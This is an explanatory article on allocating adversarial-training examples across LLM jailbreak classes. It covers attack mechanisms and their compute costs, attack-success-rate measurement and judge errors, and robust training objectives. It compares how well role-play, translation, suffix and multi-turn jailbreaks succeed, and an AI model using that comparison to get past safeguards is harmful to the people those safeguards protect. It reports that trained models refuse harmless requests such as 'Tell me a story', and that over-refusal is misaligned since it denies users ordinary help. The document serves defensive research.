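# Allocating a fixed adversarial training budget across attack classes

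## Attack classes, training budgets and attack success rates

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs designed to fool it. For a language model such as a chatbot, most of these inputs are jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworked to get an answer where the model would refuse the plain request. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 such examples for its next model and knows of five kinds of attack: persuasive paraphrases, role-play, translations into languages the model handles badly, character strings tuned by a search algorithm, and conversations that approach the request over many turns. An even split of 2,000 examples each may be inefficient. If the model already resists role-play, it would learn little from most of those 2,000 examples. Training on paraphrases may also make it more robust to role-play, an effect known as transfer. Some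 attacks also cost far more to produce than others.

Each kind of attack is an attack class, a set of adversarial inputs grouped by how they are made. The 10,000 examples are the budget, and the share that goes to each class is the allocation. A team that wants the lowest average attack success rate may well choose a different allocation from a team that worries most about the class that succeeds most often.

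### How one training step works

Training starts from a harmful request and two possible answers to it, an unsafe one that an attacker wants and a safe one that the developer wants. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) used the same short refusal as the safe answer every time. An attack algorithm alters the request to make the model as likely as possible to give the unsafe answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make it less likely to give the unsafe answer to the altered request and more likely to give the safe one. The cycle repeats with other requests, and each new attack targets the updated model.

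The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has three parts. It comes from the HarmBench project, and both Xhonneux and colleagues and *MIXAT* (2025) build on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked request, $\hat{y}$ the unsafe answer, $y_s$ the safe answer, and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer. The first term falls as the unsafe answer becomes less likely, so it trains the model not to give that answer. The second trains the model to give the safe answer. The third uses a separate set $D_u$ of ordinary, unattacked questions with good replies, and trains the model to keep giving those replies.

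Without the third term, a model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the HarmBench developers added the term after running into this problem. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, the optimizer could also keep improving the first term by making an already improbable answer even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which further progress on the first two terms counts for almost nothing. They also give each of the three terms a weight, which has to be tuned as well.

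Attack classes enter through $\hat{x}$. Formally,

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in N(x)} \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. For paraphrases, $N(x)$ contains rewordings of the request. For suffix attacks, it contains the request followed by any string of a fixed length. The rest of the loss stays the same, so an allocation amounts to a rule for how often training draws its attacks from each of these sets.

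### What counts as a class

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism. Some attacks search for an input using numerical signals from the model, such as gradients or output probabilities. Others make small surface edits to the prompt, have a second language model write and refine it, or spread the request over a conversation. The remaining types exploit a quirk of a particular model, such as poor handling of some languages, use human-designed persuasion and framing, or mutate ready-made templates.

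All of these are discrete attacks, meaning they consist of text that somebody could type. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a continuous attack changes those numbers directly, within a fixed distance of the originals. The result generally doesn't correspond to any text, so nobody can enter it into a chat window, but it is useful in training because it takes little compute. Xhonneux and colleagues trained four small models with continuous attacks and then tested them with three discrete attacks. Average robustness rose on all four, though on two of the models one of the three attacks still succeeded often.

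Attacks can be grouped by the topic of harm as well as by mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate dimensions and reports results for eleven attacks crossed with eleven hazards on eight open-weight models. Sorted by mechanism, role-play and template attacks were among the most successful, along with attacks that wrap the request in some other format. Sorted by hazard, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons showed the largest increases in unsafe answers. A team looking for its worst class would therefore collect role-play examples if it sorted by mechanism and violent crime examples if it sorted by hazard.

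Attack classes can also be defined by language or target group. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compares ten languages. English is the safest for the open-source models it tests but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet, so the weak class can differ between models. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used the same four attack strategies to try to elicit hate speech against each of 16 minority groups. Within a single model, the share of attacks resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. A benchmark that combines all of these attacks into one "identity hate" class would not show this variation.

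Crossing every dimension with every other leaves few examples for each class. Five mechanisms, eleven hazards and ten languages make 550 classes, so 10,000 examples spread evenly would give each class about 18.

The choice of how to group attacks into classes can change which class is worst. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) measured five classes on seven open-weight models, with 50 prompts per class. On Llama-3.2-3B, hypothetical framing was the worst class, succeeding 82% of the time, compared with 60% for obfuscated text and 2% for role-play. If role-play and hypothetical framing were merged into a single "fiction" class, its rate would be 42% and obfuscated text would become the worst class, even though the model and its answers would be the same.

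### Three budgets

A team can measure its training budget in examples (ten thousand, say), in the computation used to generate attacks, or in training steps. These measures differ because a team can generate an attack once and train on it many times. R2D2, the HarmBench project's own training method, refreshes each attack only every few steps to reduce computation. Reusing attacks can make the model less robust. In *MIXAT*, a model trained on attacks generated in advance against the original model was much easier to break than one trained on fresh attacks throughout.

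The compute needed for a single example varies enormously between attack classes. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) counts the passes two well-known attacks need for one harmful request. A standard search for an optimized suffix takes 256,000 forward passes (each a run of the model over an input) and 500 backward passes (which calculate gradients and need more compute). An attack in which a second language model refines the prompt takes up to about 60,000 forward passes, plus judging. Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 passes in all for a continuous attack.

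Generating 2,000 examples of each attack takes roughly 512 million passes for the suffixes, 120 million for the refined prompts and 40,000 for the continuous attacks. By the same estimates, 60 million passes would produce about 230 suffixes or 1,000 refined prompts. Splitting the examples equally therefore splits the compute very unequally, and vice versa. These counts are rough because a pass through a large attacker model takes more compute than a pass through a small target.

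Developers can reduce the compute that the more demanding attacks need by running them less thoroughly. R2D2 uses 2,570 passes for each suffix, about a hundredth of the number in a full search, but still 128.5 times as many as a continuous example needs. *MIXAT* reports that using suffixes for even a tenth of the training examples made a run several times more expensive, while persuasive paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run.

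### Four rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce a response a judge labels harmful. The judge is usually another language model, which is given both the original harmful request and the response and outputs yes or no.

Many studies report the attack success rate as the share of *requests* for which at least one of $K$ attempts succeeded, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, that share is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 attempts, the number used in one of their examples, the share is 98%. They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for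 the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, using a somewhat different judge. Attack classes therefore need the same number of attempts per request when their success rates are used to allocate training, because otherwise the class with the highest rate may just be the one that got the most attempts.

Worst-class ASR is the highest ASR among the classes considered. At-least-one ASR, which *MIXAT* uses as its main measure, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. It is never lower than worst-class ASR when both use the same requests and attempts, and it is often much higher because different attacks succeed on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar measure, Union Coverage, which counts a request as broken if any tested configuration of an attack succeeds on it.

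Adversarial training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble attacks. The table shows all four quantities for the small model Zephyr-7B, as reported in *MIXAT*. The first column is the plain average of the success rates of seven attacks, counting direct requests as one.

| Training method | Mean ASR | Worst-class ASR | At-least-one ASR | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
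|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (optimized suffixes) | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous attacks on embeddings | 17.1% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Continuous attacks on hidden layers, fine-tuning variant | 18.6% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |

The last two methods have nearly the same mean ASR, but their worst-class ASRs differ by 25 points. A mean can hide large differences between attack classes. For example, suffix attacks never succeeded against R2D2, which trains on them, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded 65% of the time.

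The final column gives reason to doubt the other three, because all of these methods gain some of their robustness by refusing requests they should answer. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that sound a bit like harmful ones, and R2D2 answered only a third of them. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely, and that polite phrasing also worked for harmful requests. The model had apparently learned to refuse the commanding tone of its training examples. Over-refusal can also be uneven. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that merely mentioning a demographic group can trigger a refusal.

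### What forty prompts can show

The figures in that table come from 40 harmful requests, so each success changes a rate by 2.5 points, and a 5-point difference between two classes is only two answers. Beyer and colleagues complain that test sets this small are common and that papers rarely state the uncertainty, and they recommend exact binomial intervals. Even with 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

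An attack class with no successes on 40 prompts could still have a true success rate of about 7%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 40 independent tries is $(1-p)^{40}$, which drops to 5% only when $p$ reaches 7.2%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 prompts without a success. Maple and colleagues have 24 prompts per hazard, so zero successes for one model, one attack and one hazard are compatible with a true rate of almost 12%.

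Measured worst-class ASR also tends to be too high, because taking the highest of several noisy rates favours those that chance has raised. If five classes all have a true ASR of 10% and each is tested on its own 40 prompts, the highest measured rate will average nearly 16%. One class will usually measure worst even though all five are equal, and a team that relies on this result will spend its budget on a class picked by chance. A simple precaution is to pick the worst class on one set of prompts and measure its rate on another.

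### When the judge is wrong

More prompts do nothing about errors by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. When true rates are low, the second term dominates. Suppose two classes both have a true rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses in one class and 20% in the other, the measured rates are 6.4% and 23.5%. This could easily happen in practice, since some attacks produce garbled or strange responses that confuse judges more than ordinary text does.

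*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured ASR can depend on the evaluator. The study ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three evaluators. Translating requests into languages with little training data had a mean ASR of 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The mean ASR was 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% with a language model instructed to check whether the response was specific and convincing. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two evaluators and last under the third, where persuasive paraphrases led with 52.7%. In 31 of 50 responses examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English, which may explain the disagreement. A team that allocated its training budget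 by phrase-matching ASR would have put the most into translations. Phrase matching is plainly wrong on those 31 responses, but the study has no human labels to show which evaluator is most accurate overall.

Errors in measured attack success rates can have mundane causes. Niloy and Rahaman first measured 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a second judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The first judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the newer model's refusals used curly ones. The second judge's results also need caution. It gave obfuscated text the highest pooled rate of the five classes, 62.3%, but only because it counted partial answers. It rated 7.1% of the responses to obfuscated text as fully harmful.

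Using a better language model as the judge may not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers agreed in 1,437 cases. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out every response the first judge rated safe, so it tests judges on hard cases, and they would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. But the flagged responses are the ones an ASR counts. In one comparison, an attack that samples a great many responses per request had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

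If a team knows a judge's error rates for an attack class, it can solve the formula for the true rate, $\alpha = (\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR})/(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$. It has to estimate those error rates separately for each class by paying people to label a sample of responses, including some that the judge passed as safe.

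## Average, worst-class and intermediate training objectives

A team that has a reliable attack success rate for every class still has to combine those rates into one quantity for training to reduce. Suppose that 45% of the attacks on its chatbot are paraphrases, 45% are role-play and 10% are multi-turn conversations, and that it can release either of two models:

| | Paraphrases | Role-play | Multi-turn | Average ASR | Worst-class ASR |
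|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 20% |
| Model B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 8% |

If attackers keep to their present habits, model A gives fewer harmful responses. If they all move to multi-turn conversations, model B does. Real attackers will probably do something in between. When a share $s$ of them switch to the weakest class and the rest carry on as before, the overall success rates, in percent, are

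$$\text{A: } 3.8(1-s) + 20s \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 6.2(1-s) + 8s$$

The two are equal at 6.5% when $s = 1/6$, so B is better once more than one attacker in six switches. In general, if one model's average ASR is $c$ points higher and its worst-class ASR is $g$ points lower, the break-even share is $c/(c+g)$, which here is $2.4/(2.4+12)$. When $c$ is small relative to $g$, the model with the lower worst-class ASR is better even if few attackers switch.

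### A fixed mix of attacks

The average objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$$

where $L_k(\theta)$ is the expected loss on class $k$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and $p_k$ is the share of attacks that belong to that class. It suits attackers whose habits don't depend on how the model behaves. Ordinary training minimizes this objective by default, with the class shares in the training data as $p_k$. A team that trains on 2,000 examples from each of five classes is therefore giving each class a weight of 20%, whether or not real attackers use them equally.

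Logs of real traffic can supply better values of $p_k$, although they leave out attacks that nobody detected. Test sets usually can't supply better values. For example, annotators wrote the prompts in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, so the proportions reflect that design, not how often people make such requests.

If some successful attacks do more damage than others, the team can multiply each class's term by a severity weight $v_k$ and minimize $\sum_k p_k v_k L_k(\theta)$. In the example, if a successful multi-turn attack does more than three times as much harm as one from any other class, model B has the lower expected harm even when no attackers switch classes.

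*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, computes a similar quantity from individual responses. A judge scores each response that complies with a harmful query on how complete it is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the necessary resources are, and how far it goes beyond public sources. Refusals and empty responses score zero, and the mean over all queries is the expected harm. FUSE also reports the severity of compliant responses and the rate of non-compliance separately. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping such figures apart because a single number can hide what produced it. A model that answers 10% of harmful requests with a severity of 80 has the same expected harm as one that answers 80% with a severity of 10, but the two models need different fixes.

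Severity weights are hard to set. The scale in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* runs from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). It ranks responses but doesn't establish that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1, and for the gravest harms the true ratio could be in the thousands. Severity also depends mainly on what the attacker asks for. An attacker can use the same role-play to request an insult or help with a violent crime, so a weight for "role-play" is an average over whatever people currently use it to request.

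### Attackers who find the weakest class

The worst-class objective replaces the weighted sum with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$$

On the right, $q$ ranges over every mix of classes. This is group DRO, the form of distributionally robust optimization that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied to image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst mix puts all its weight on a single class. Therefore, no mix of the same attacks can have a higher ASR than the worst class. The overall success rate of attacks on model B can't exceed 8%, however attackers split them among the three classes, while the rate for model A can reach 20%.

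This objective assumes an attacker who finds the weakest class and then uses only that class. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, who tests a pool of candidate jailbreaks to find a universal one, meaning one that works on at least a set fraction of the requests in some domain. Its main measure is the expected cost of this search in dollars. Cheap attempts and a high share of working candidates lower the cost, while the extra testing needed to confirm that a candidate is reliable raises it.

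Taking the plain maximum over classes assumes that this search is free and that all classes cost the same to use. When costs differ, the weakest class for an attacker is the one with the lowest cost per success. An attack that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $25 per success, whereas one that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 6% of the time costs about $1.67. The second attack has a lower ASR but is the better choice for an attacker who can make many attempts.

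### Objectives between the average and the maximum

The switching calculation is already an intermediate objective. A team that expects a share $s$ of attackers to switch can minimize

$$(1-s)\sum_k p_k L_k(\theta) + s \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

which is the average at $s=0$ and the worst-class objective at $s=1$. Two other families are more common in the literature.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\delta$ of cases. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as a contest over example weights:

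$$\text{CVaR}_\delta = \max_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i \ell_i \quad\text{with } 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\delta},\; \sum_i w_i = N$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The adversary's best strategy is to give the maximum weight $1/\delta$ to the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss and zero to the others. This corresponds to attackers who can make any attack up to $1/\delta$ times as common as expected. With $\delta$ at 40%, multi-turn conversations in the example could grow from 10% of attacks to 25%.

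The "cases" can be individual examples as well as classes, so CVaR can be used without class labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if $\delta$ is no larger than the share of the smallest class, CVaR over examples is at least as high as the loss of the worst class. This is because the worst class makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of the data, so its mean loss can't exceed the mean loss of the worst $\delta$ of examples. Reducing CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-class loss, even if the team doesn't know which class each example belongs to. At this setting, CVaR over examples is harsher than the worst-class objective, not a compromise between it and the average, because it can combine the hardest examples from several classes.

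This guarantee is difficult to use when one class is small, because training code usually approximates CVaR by keeping only the highest-loss examples in each batch. Wang and colleagues keep $\delta$ at or above 0.5, since at 0.3 a batch of 128 would leave 38 examples, and updates based on so few can destabilize training. Covering a class that makes up 10% of attacks would require lowering $\delta$ to 0.1, which would leave 12 examples.

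CVaR over examples also doesn't help compare models when each attack is scored only as a success or failure. If 4% of attacks succeed, the worst 10% contains all of the successes, and CVaR is 40%. If 8% succeed, it is 80%. CVaR here equals the average ASR multiplied by ten, up to a limit of 100%, so it ranks models as the average does. It adds information only when it is computed with a graded loss, such as the one used in training, or over attack classes instead of examples.

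A divergence ball limits the total change in the mix instead of the growth of each part. A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$, which is zero when the mix $q$ equals the expected mix $p$. Training then minimizes the worst average loss over all mixes within a distance $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to single adversarial examples, and rewrite the inner maximum in a form that is easier to compute. For classes, and without a small stabilizing term that they add, it is

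$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda \log \sum_k p_k\, e^{L_k(\theta)/\lambda}\right\}$$

When $\lambda$ is large, the second term is close to the average loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the exponential makes the highest losses dominate, and the term approaches the maximum loss. The stabilizing term of Zhang and colleagues keeps the effective value of $\lambda$ above zero, so their objective never fully becomes the worst-case objective.

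The radius $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret intuitively. For models A and B the break-even radius is about 0.092, which a team could hardly have guessed without working out that it corresponds to a rise in multi-turn attacks from 10% to 25%. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that divergence-ball objectives are worst-case mixtures of CVaRs at different fractions, but also that it is difficult to match a given radius to a given subpopulation size. Sagawa and colleagues also object that a ball around the whole training distribution can contain implausible mixes, and that training for these makes a model overly pessimistic. This is one of their reasons for building the set of possible mixes from known groups.

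For the two models in the example, the objectives work out as follows, with the classes as cases and ASR as the loss:

| Objective | Attackers assumed | Model B is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Keep to the expected mix | Never |
| Partial switching | A share $s$ move to the weakest class | $s$ is above 1/6 |
| CVaR | Make any class up to $1/\delta$ times as common | $\delta$ is below 40% |
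| KL ball | Change the mix by a limited total amount | $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.092 |
| Worst class | Use only the weakest class | Always |

All three intermediate thresholds correspond to the same mix, in which a quarter of attacks are multi-turn conversations. A team unsure which intermediate objective to use could first ask how common each class might plausibly become, then set $s$, $\delta$ or $\varepsilon$ to match.

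### Attackers who try everything

Somebody who badly wants an answer to one particular request may try every attack on it. At-least-one ASR measures how often this works. When $a_k$ is the ASR of class $k$ and all classes use the same requests,

$$\max_k a_k \;\le\; \text{at-least-one ASR} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k a_k\Big)$$

The success rate of the most successful class is a lower bound on the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, because that share includes every request the class breaks. The sum of the classes' success rates is an upper bound, because it counts each broken request once for every class that breaks it. The lower bound can fail if the classes use different requests, since one class may have had easier ones.

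On the final model that *MIXAT* trained from Zephyr-7B, optimized suffixes succeeded on five of 40 requests, human-written jailbreaks succeeded on two, and the other five attacks succeeded on none. The at-least-one ASR therefore had to be between 12.5% and 17.5%. It was measured at 15%, or six requests, so both attacks must have succeeded on exactly one request. Removing every human-written jailbreak would lower the total from six to five, while removing the suffixes would lower it to two.

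With weaker models the upper bound is often useless. For R2D2, the seven rates add up to 147.5%, while the measured value was 77.5%. Treating the attacks as independent might give a better estimate, but it is still too high, at about 87%. For the fine-tuning variant of the model trained with continuous attacks on its hidden layers, the measured value was 52.5%, compared with 78% under independence. Different attacks apparently tend to succeed on the same requests, so an attacker gains less from trying all of them than if they were independent. For models A and B, the bounds are 20–24% and 8–20%, so B does at least as well as A against these attackers however much the attacks overlap.

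As a training objective, this attacker calls for the maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_k \ell_k(x;\theta)\right]$$

where $\ell_k(x;\theta)$ is the loss when class $k$ attacks request $x$. Adversarial training already has this shape within a single class. Extending it to several classes means running every attack on every request and keeping the strongest, which would let the most expensive attack set the cost of each step. *MIXAT* describes a variant that merges paraphrases and continuous attacks into one set of alterations on paper. In practice the code picks one of the two losses at random for each batch, which makes it an average objective with fixed weights.

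### How much attackers adapt

The argument for the worst-class objective is that attackers adapt. Once someone posts a jailbreak that works, its share of traffic can rise far above anything in last year's logs. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. When they trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and did not update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

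Most of those jailbreaks were selected by a simulation, though. Piet and colleagues took vote counts from a website that ranked jailbreaks and sampled ten per day. Half of the simulated users were novices, who chose jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, and half were experienced users, who chose in proportion to how fast the votes were growing. The prompts are real, but the speed at which the mix changes depends partly on these assumed selection rules. The simulation also doesn't exactly match the worst-class attacker, since even the experienced users spread their choices across all the trending jailbreaks.

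Keeping the frequencies up to date could let the average objective handle a changing mix of attacks. Piet and colleagues provide some support for this. When they retrained their detector every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But their detector is a small separate model. They point out that retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, and that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. For the language model itself, the frequencies have to remain accurate for as long as the model is in use.

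Attackers also differ in skill and money. The same study leaves out optimized suffixes because they are expensive, need expertise and seem to be less common in practice. If few people can use the weakest class, the share who switch to it may stay small. These studies did not measure that share directly. Choosing model A would still require strong evidence that attackers stick to their habits, because the break-even point is as low as one in six.

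### When one class takes over

The objections to the maximum concern cases where the worst class is a poor guide to where training should go, as can happen with labelling errors. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss because the model is handling it correctly, and worst-case training then concentrates on it.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on a dataset of 5,049 criminal records used to predict reoffending. They compared average training with two worst-case methods, one based on CVaR and the other on a divergence ball. The worst-case methods had lower accuracy than average training, both overall and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest-to-fit examples, the worst-case methods became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, performance fell slightly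 with average training and sharply with the worst-case methods.

To fix this, they discard a small fraction of the highest-loss examples at each step before computing the worst-case loss. This is risky in adversarial training because the discarded examples could be the rare attacks that the team most needs to learn from, rather than labelling errors.

Errors in measuring a whole class can also distort the maximum more than the average. If a judge overstates the ASR of a class that makes up 10% of attacks by 20 points, the average rises by 2 points, but the maximum can rise by the full 20. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the ranking of low-resource translations depended heavily on the judge, so that class alone could have determined a worst-class objective.

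Another complaint is that the maximum treats a rare way of getting a rude joke as more urgent than a common way of getting dangerous instructions, if the joke has the higher ASR. Severity weights help here too, since the team can minimize $\max_k v_k L_k(\theta)$. A better repair may be to ask which classes an attacker could actually swap. Somebody who wants help with a violent crime can move from paraphrases to role-play, but gains nothing from a weakness that only produces rude jokes. That suggests taking the maximum over attack mechanisms and the average over topics of harm:

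$$\min_\theta \sum_h p_h v_h \max_k L_{hk}(\theta)$$

where $h$ is the topic and $k$ the mechanism. The drawback is that each combination of topic and mechanism would have few examples behind its estimate, which makes the maximum less reliable.

The hardest case is a class that training can barely improve. Suppose training cannot bring the rate for multi-turn conversations below 19%, and the team must choose between model A, with rates of 2%, 2% and 20%, and model C, with 10%, 10% and 19%. The worst-class objective selects C, which is eight points worse on each of the two common classes and one point better on the third. Model C gives fewer harmful responses than A only if about 88% of attackers switch to multi-turn conversations.

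### Subtracting what no model can achieve

The regret form of the objective measures each class against the best loss that any available model could reach on it:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \left[L_k(\theta) - L_k^*\right], \qquad L_k^* = \min_{\theta'} L_k(\theta')$$

The difference in brackets is the regret, or excess loss, and $L_k^*$ is the floor. With floors of 2%, 2% and 19%, model A has regrets of 0, 0 and 1 point, and model C has regrets of 8, 8 and 0 points, so the regret form selects A.

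Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show the same effect in a small estimation problem. A learner has to guess the mean of a distribution and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. One possible distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. The expected squared errors are:

| Answer | Always 0.1 | Coin flip | Worst error | Worst regret |
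|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training selects 0.6 because it does slightly better on the coin flip. Almost all of the error there is noise that no answer could remove, since even the true mean of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Regret training selects 0.3, which is much better on the first distribution and barely worse on the coin flip.

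Adversarial training has this noise too when the safe answers for one class vary a lot in wording. No model can predict those answers exactly, so the loss on that class stays high even when the model refuses every attack. A class whose examples all end in the same short refusal can have a loss near zero. Comparing the raw losses would shift training towards the class with varied answers, even if the model is no more vulnerable to its attacks.

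Regret can also lead to the worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with a second example. Suppose three models have these losses on two distributions:

| Model | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 | Just over 0.5 | Just over 0.5 |

The regret form selects model 2 and the plain worst case selects model 3. Model 3 is arguably the right choice, because it is only slightly worse on the first distribution and far better on the second. Regret goes wrong here because the floor of zero on the first distribution comes from a model that fails completely on the second, and neither sensible candidate comes close to that floor.

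A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on every attack class. If a class's floor is the lowest ASR that any model can reach, then all floors are zero and the regret objective is the same as the worst-class objective. An informative floor has to come from models that the team could train within its budget and that still answer harmless requests at an acceptable rate.

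Regret also doesn't directly measure harm. If every attacker switches to multi-turn conversations, model C's 19% is better than model A's 20%, however hard the class is to train against. Subtracting the floor directs effort to classes that training can still improve, but it doesn't make the remaining attacks less successful. A team may need another defense against those, such as a separate detector.

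Subtracting a constant from each class's loss does not change which model minimizes the average objective, because it lowers the total by a fixed amount. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, under conditions that allow the minimum and maximum to be swapped, the regret solution also minimizes a weighted average for some set of weights. But nobody knows those weights in advance, and finding them requires the floors.

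*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) handles this in two stages, first approximating the lowest achievable loss for each group and then minimizing the worst excess over it. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, take more care over the first stage. Their groups are patients who have had different medical tests, so some groups are harder to predict than others. For each group, they hold out some of the patients, use the rest to select and train a small model, and measure its loss on the held-out patients, repeating this until every patient has been held out. They split the remaining patients again to select the model, because choosing and testing it on the same patients would underestimate the lowest achievable loss.

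Five outer splits, five inner splits and three candidate designs require 80 training runs per group. This is feasible for tiny networks but not for most language models. A team with a fixed architecture could skip the inner splits and train one model per attack class, testing it on held-out attacks, but this would still take five extra runs for five classes.

It also matters whether a floor is too high or too low. A floor that is too high understates the class's excess loss, so training neglects the class. If the floor is too low, the class looks more improvable than it is, and setting every floor to zero gives plain worst-class training. Konti and colleagues prefer floors that are too low, so they subtract a margin from each one, using a wider margin for groups with fewer patients. An equal error in every floor does no harm because it doesn't change which class has the largest excess.

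Konti and colleagues' results suggest that the method depends on the accuracy of these estimates. On a health survey with separate features for each of three groups and floors between 0.251 and 0.323, their method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.278, against 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. Their model also shares information between groups in a different way from the alternatives, so the improvement can't be credited to the subtraction alone. On heart disease data from four hospitals, again with separate features, their method did worse than the alternatives, at 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201. They attribute this partly to how the model shares information and partly to unreliable floors. For one hospital with 123 patients, the margin had reduced the floor from 0.237 to 0.027.

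## Dividing a fixed number of examples between attack classes

A team can use an objective to compare trained models, but it has to collect its examples before it trains any. To choose an allocation, it therefore needs to predict how much each class's loss will fall when that class gets more examples. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple formula for this. The paper tests the formula on photographs, book reviews and census records, not on attacks, but it applies to any training set that consists of separate groups.

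### A loss curve for each class

If a training set has $n$ examples in total and $n_k$ of them come from class $k$, the predicted loss on that class is

$$L_k \approx d_k\, n_k^{-\beta} + t_k\, n^{-\gamma} + f_k$$

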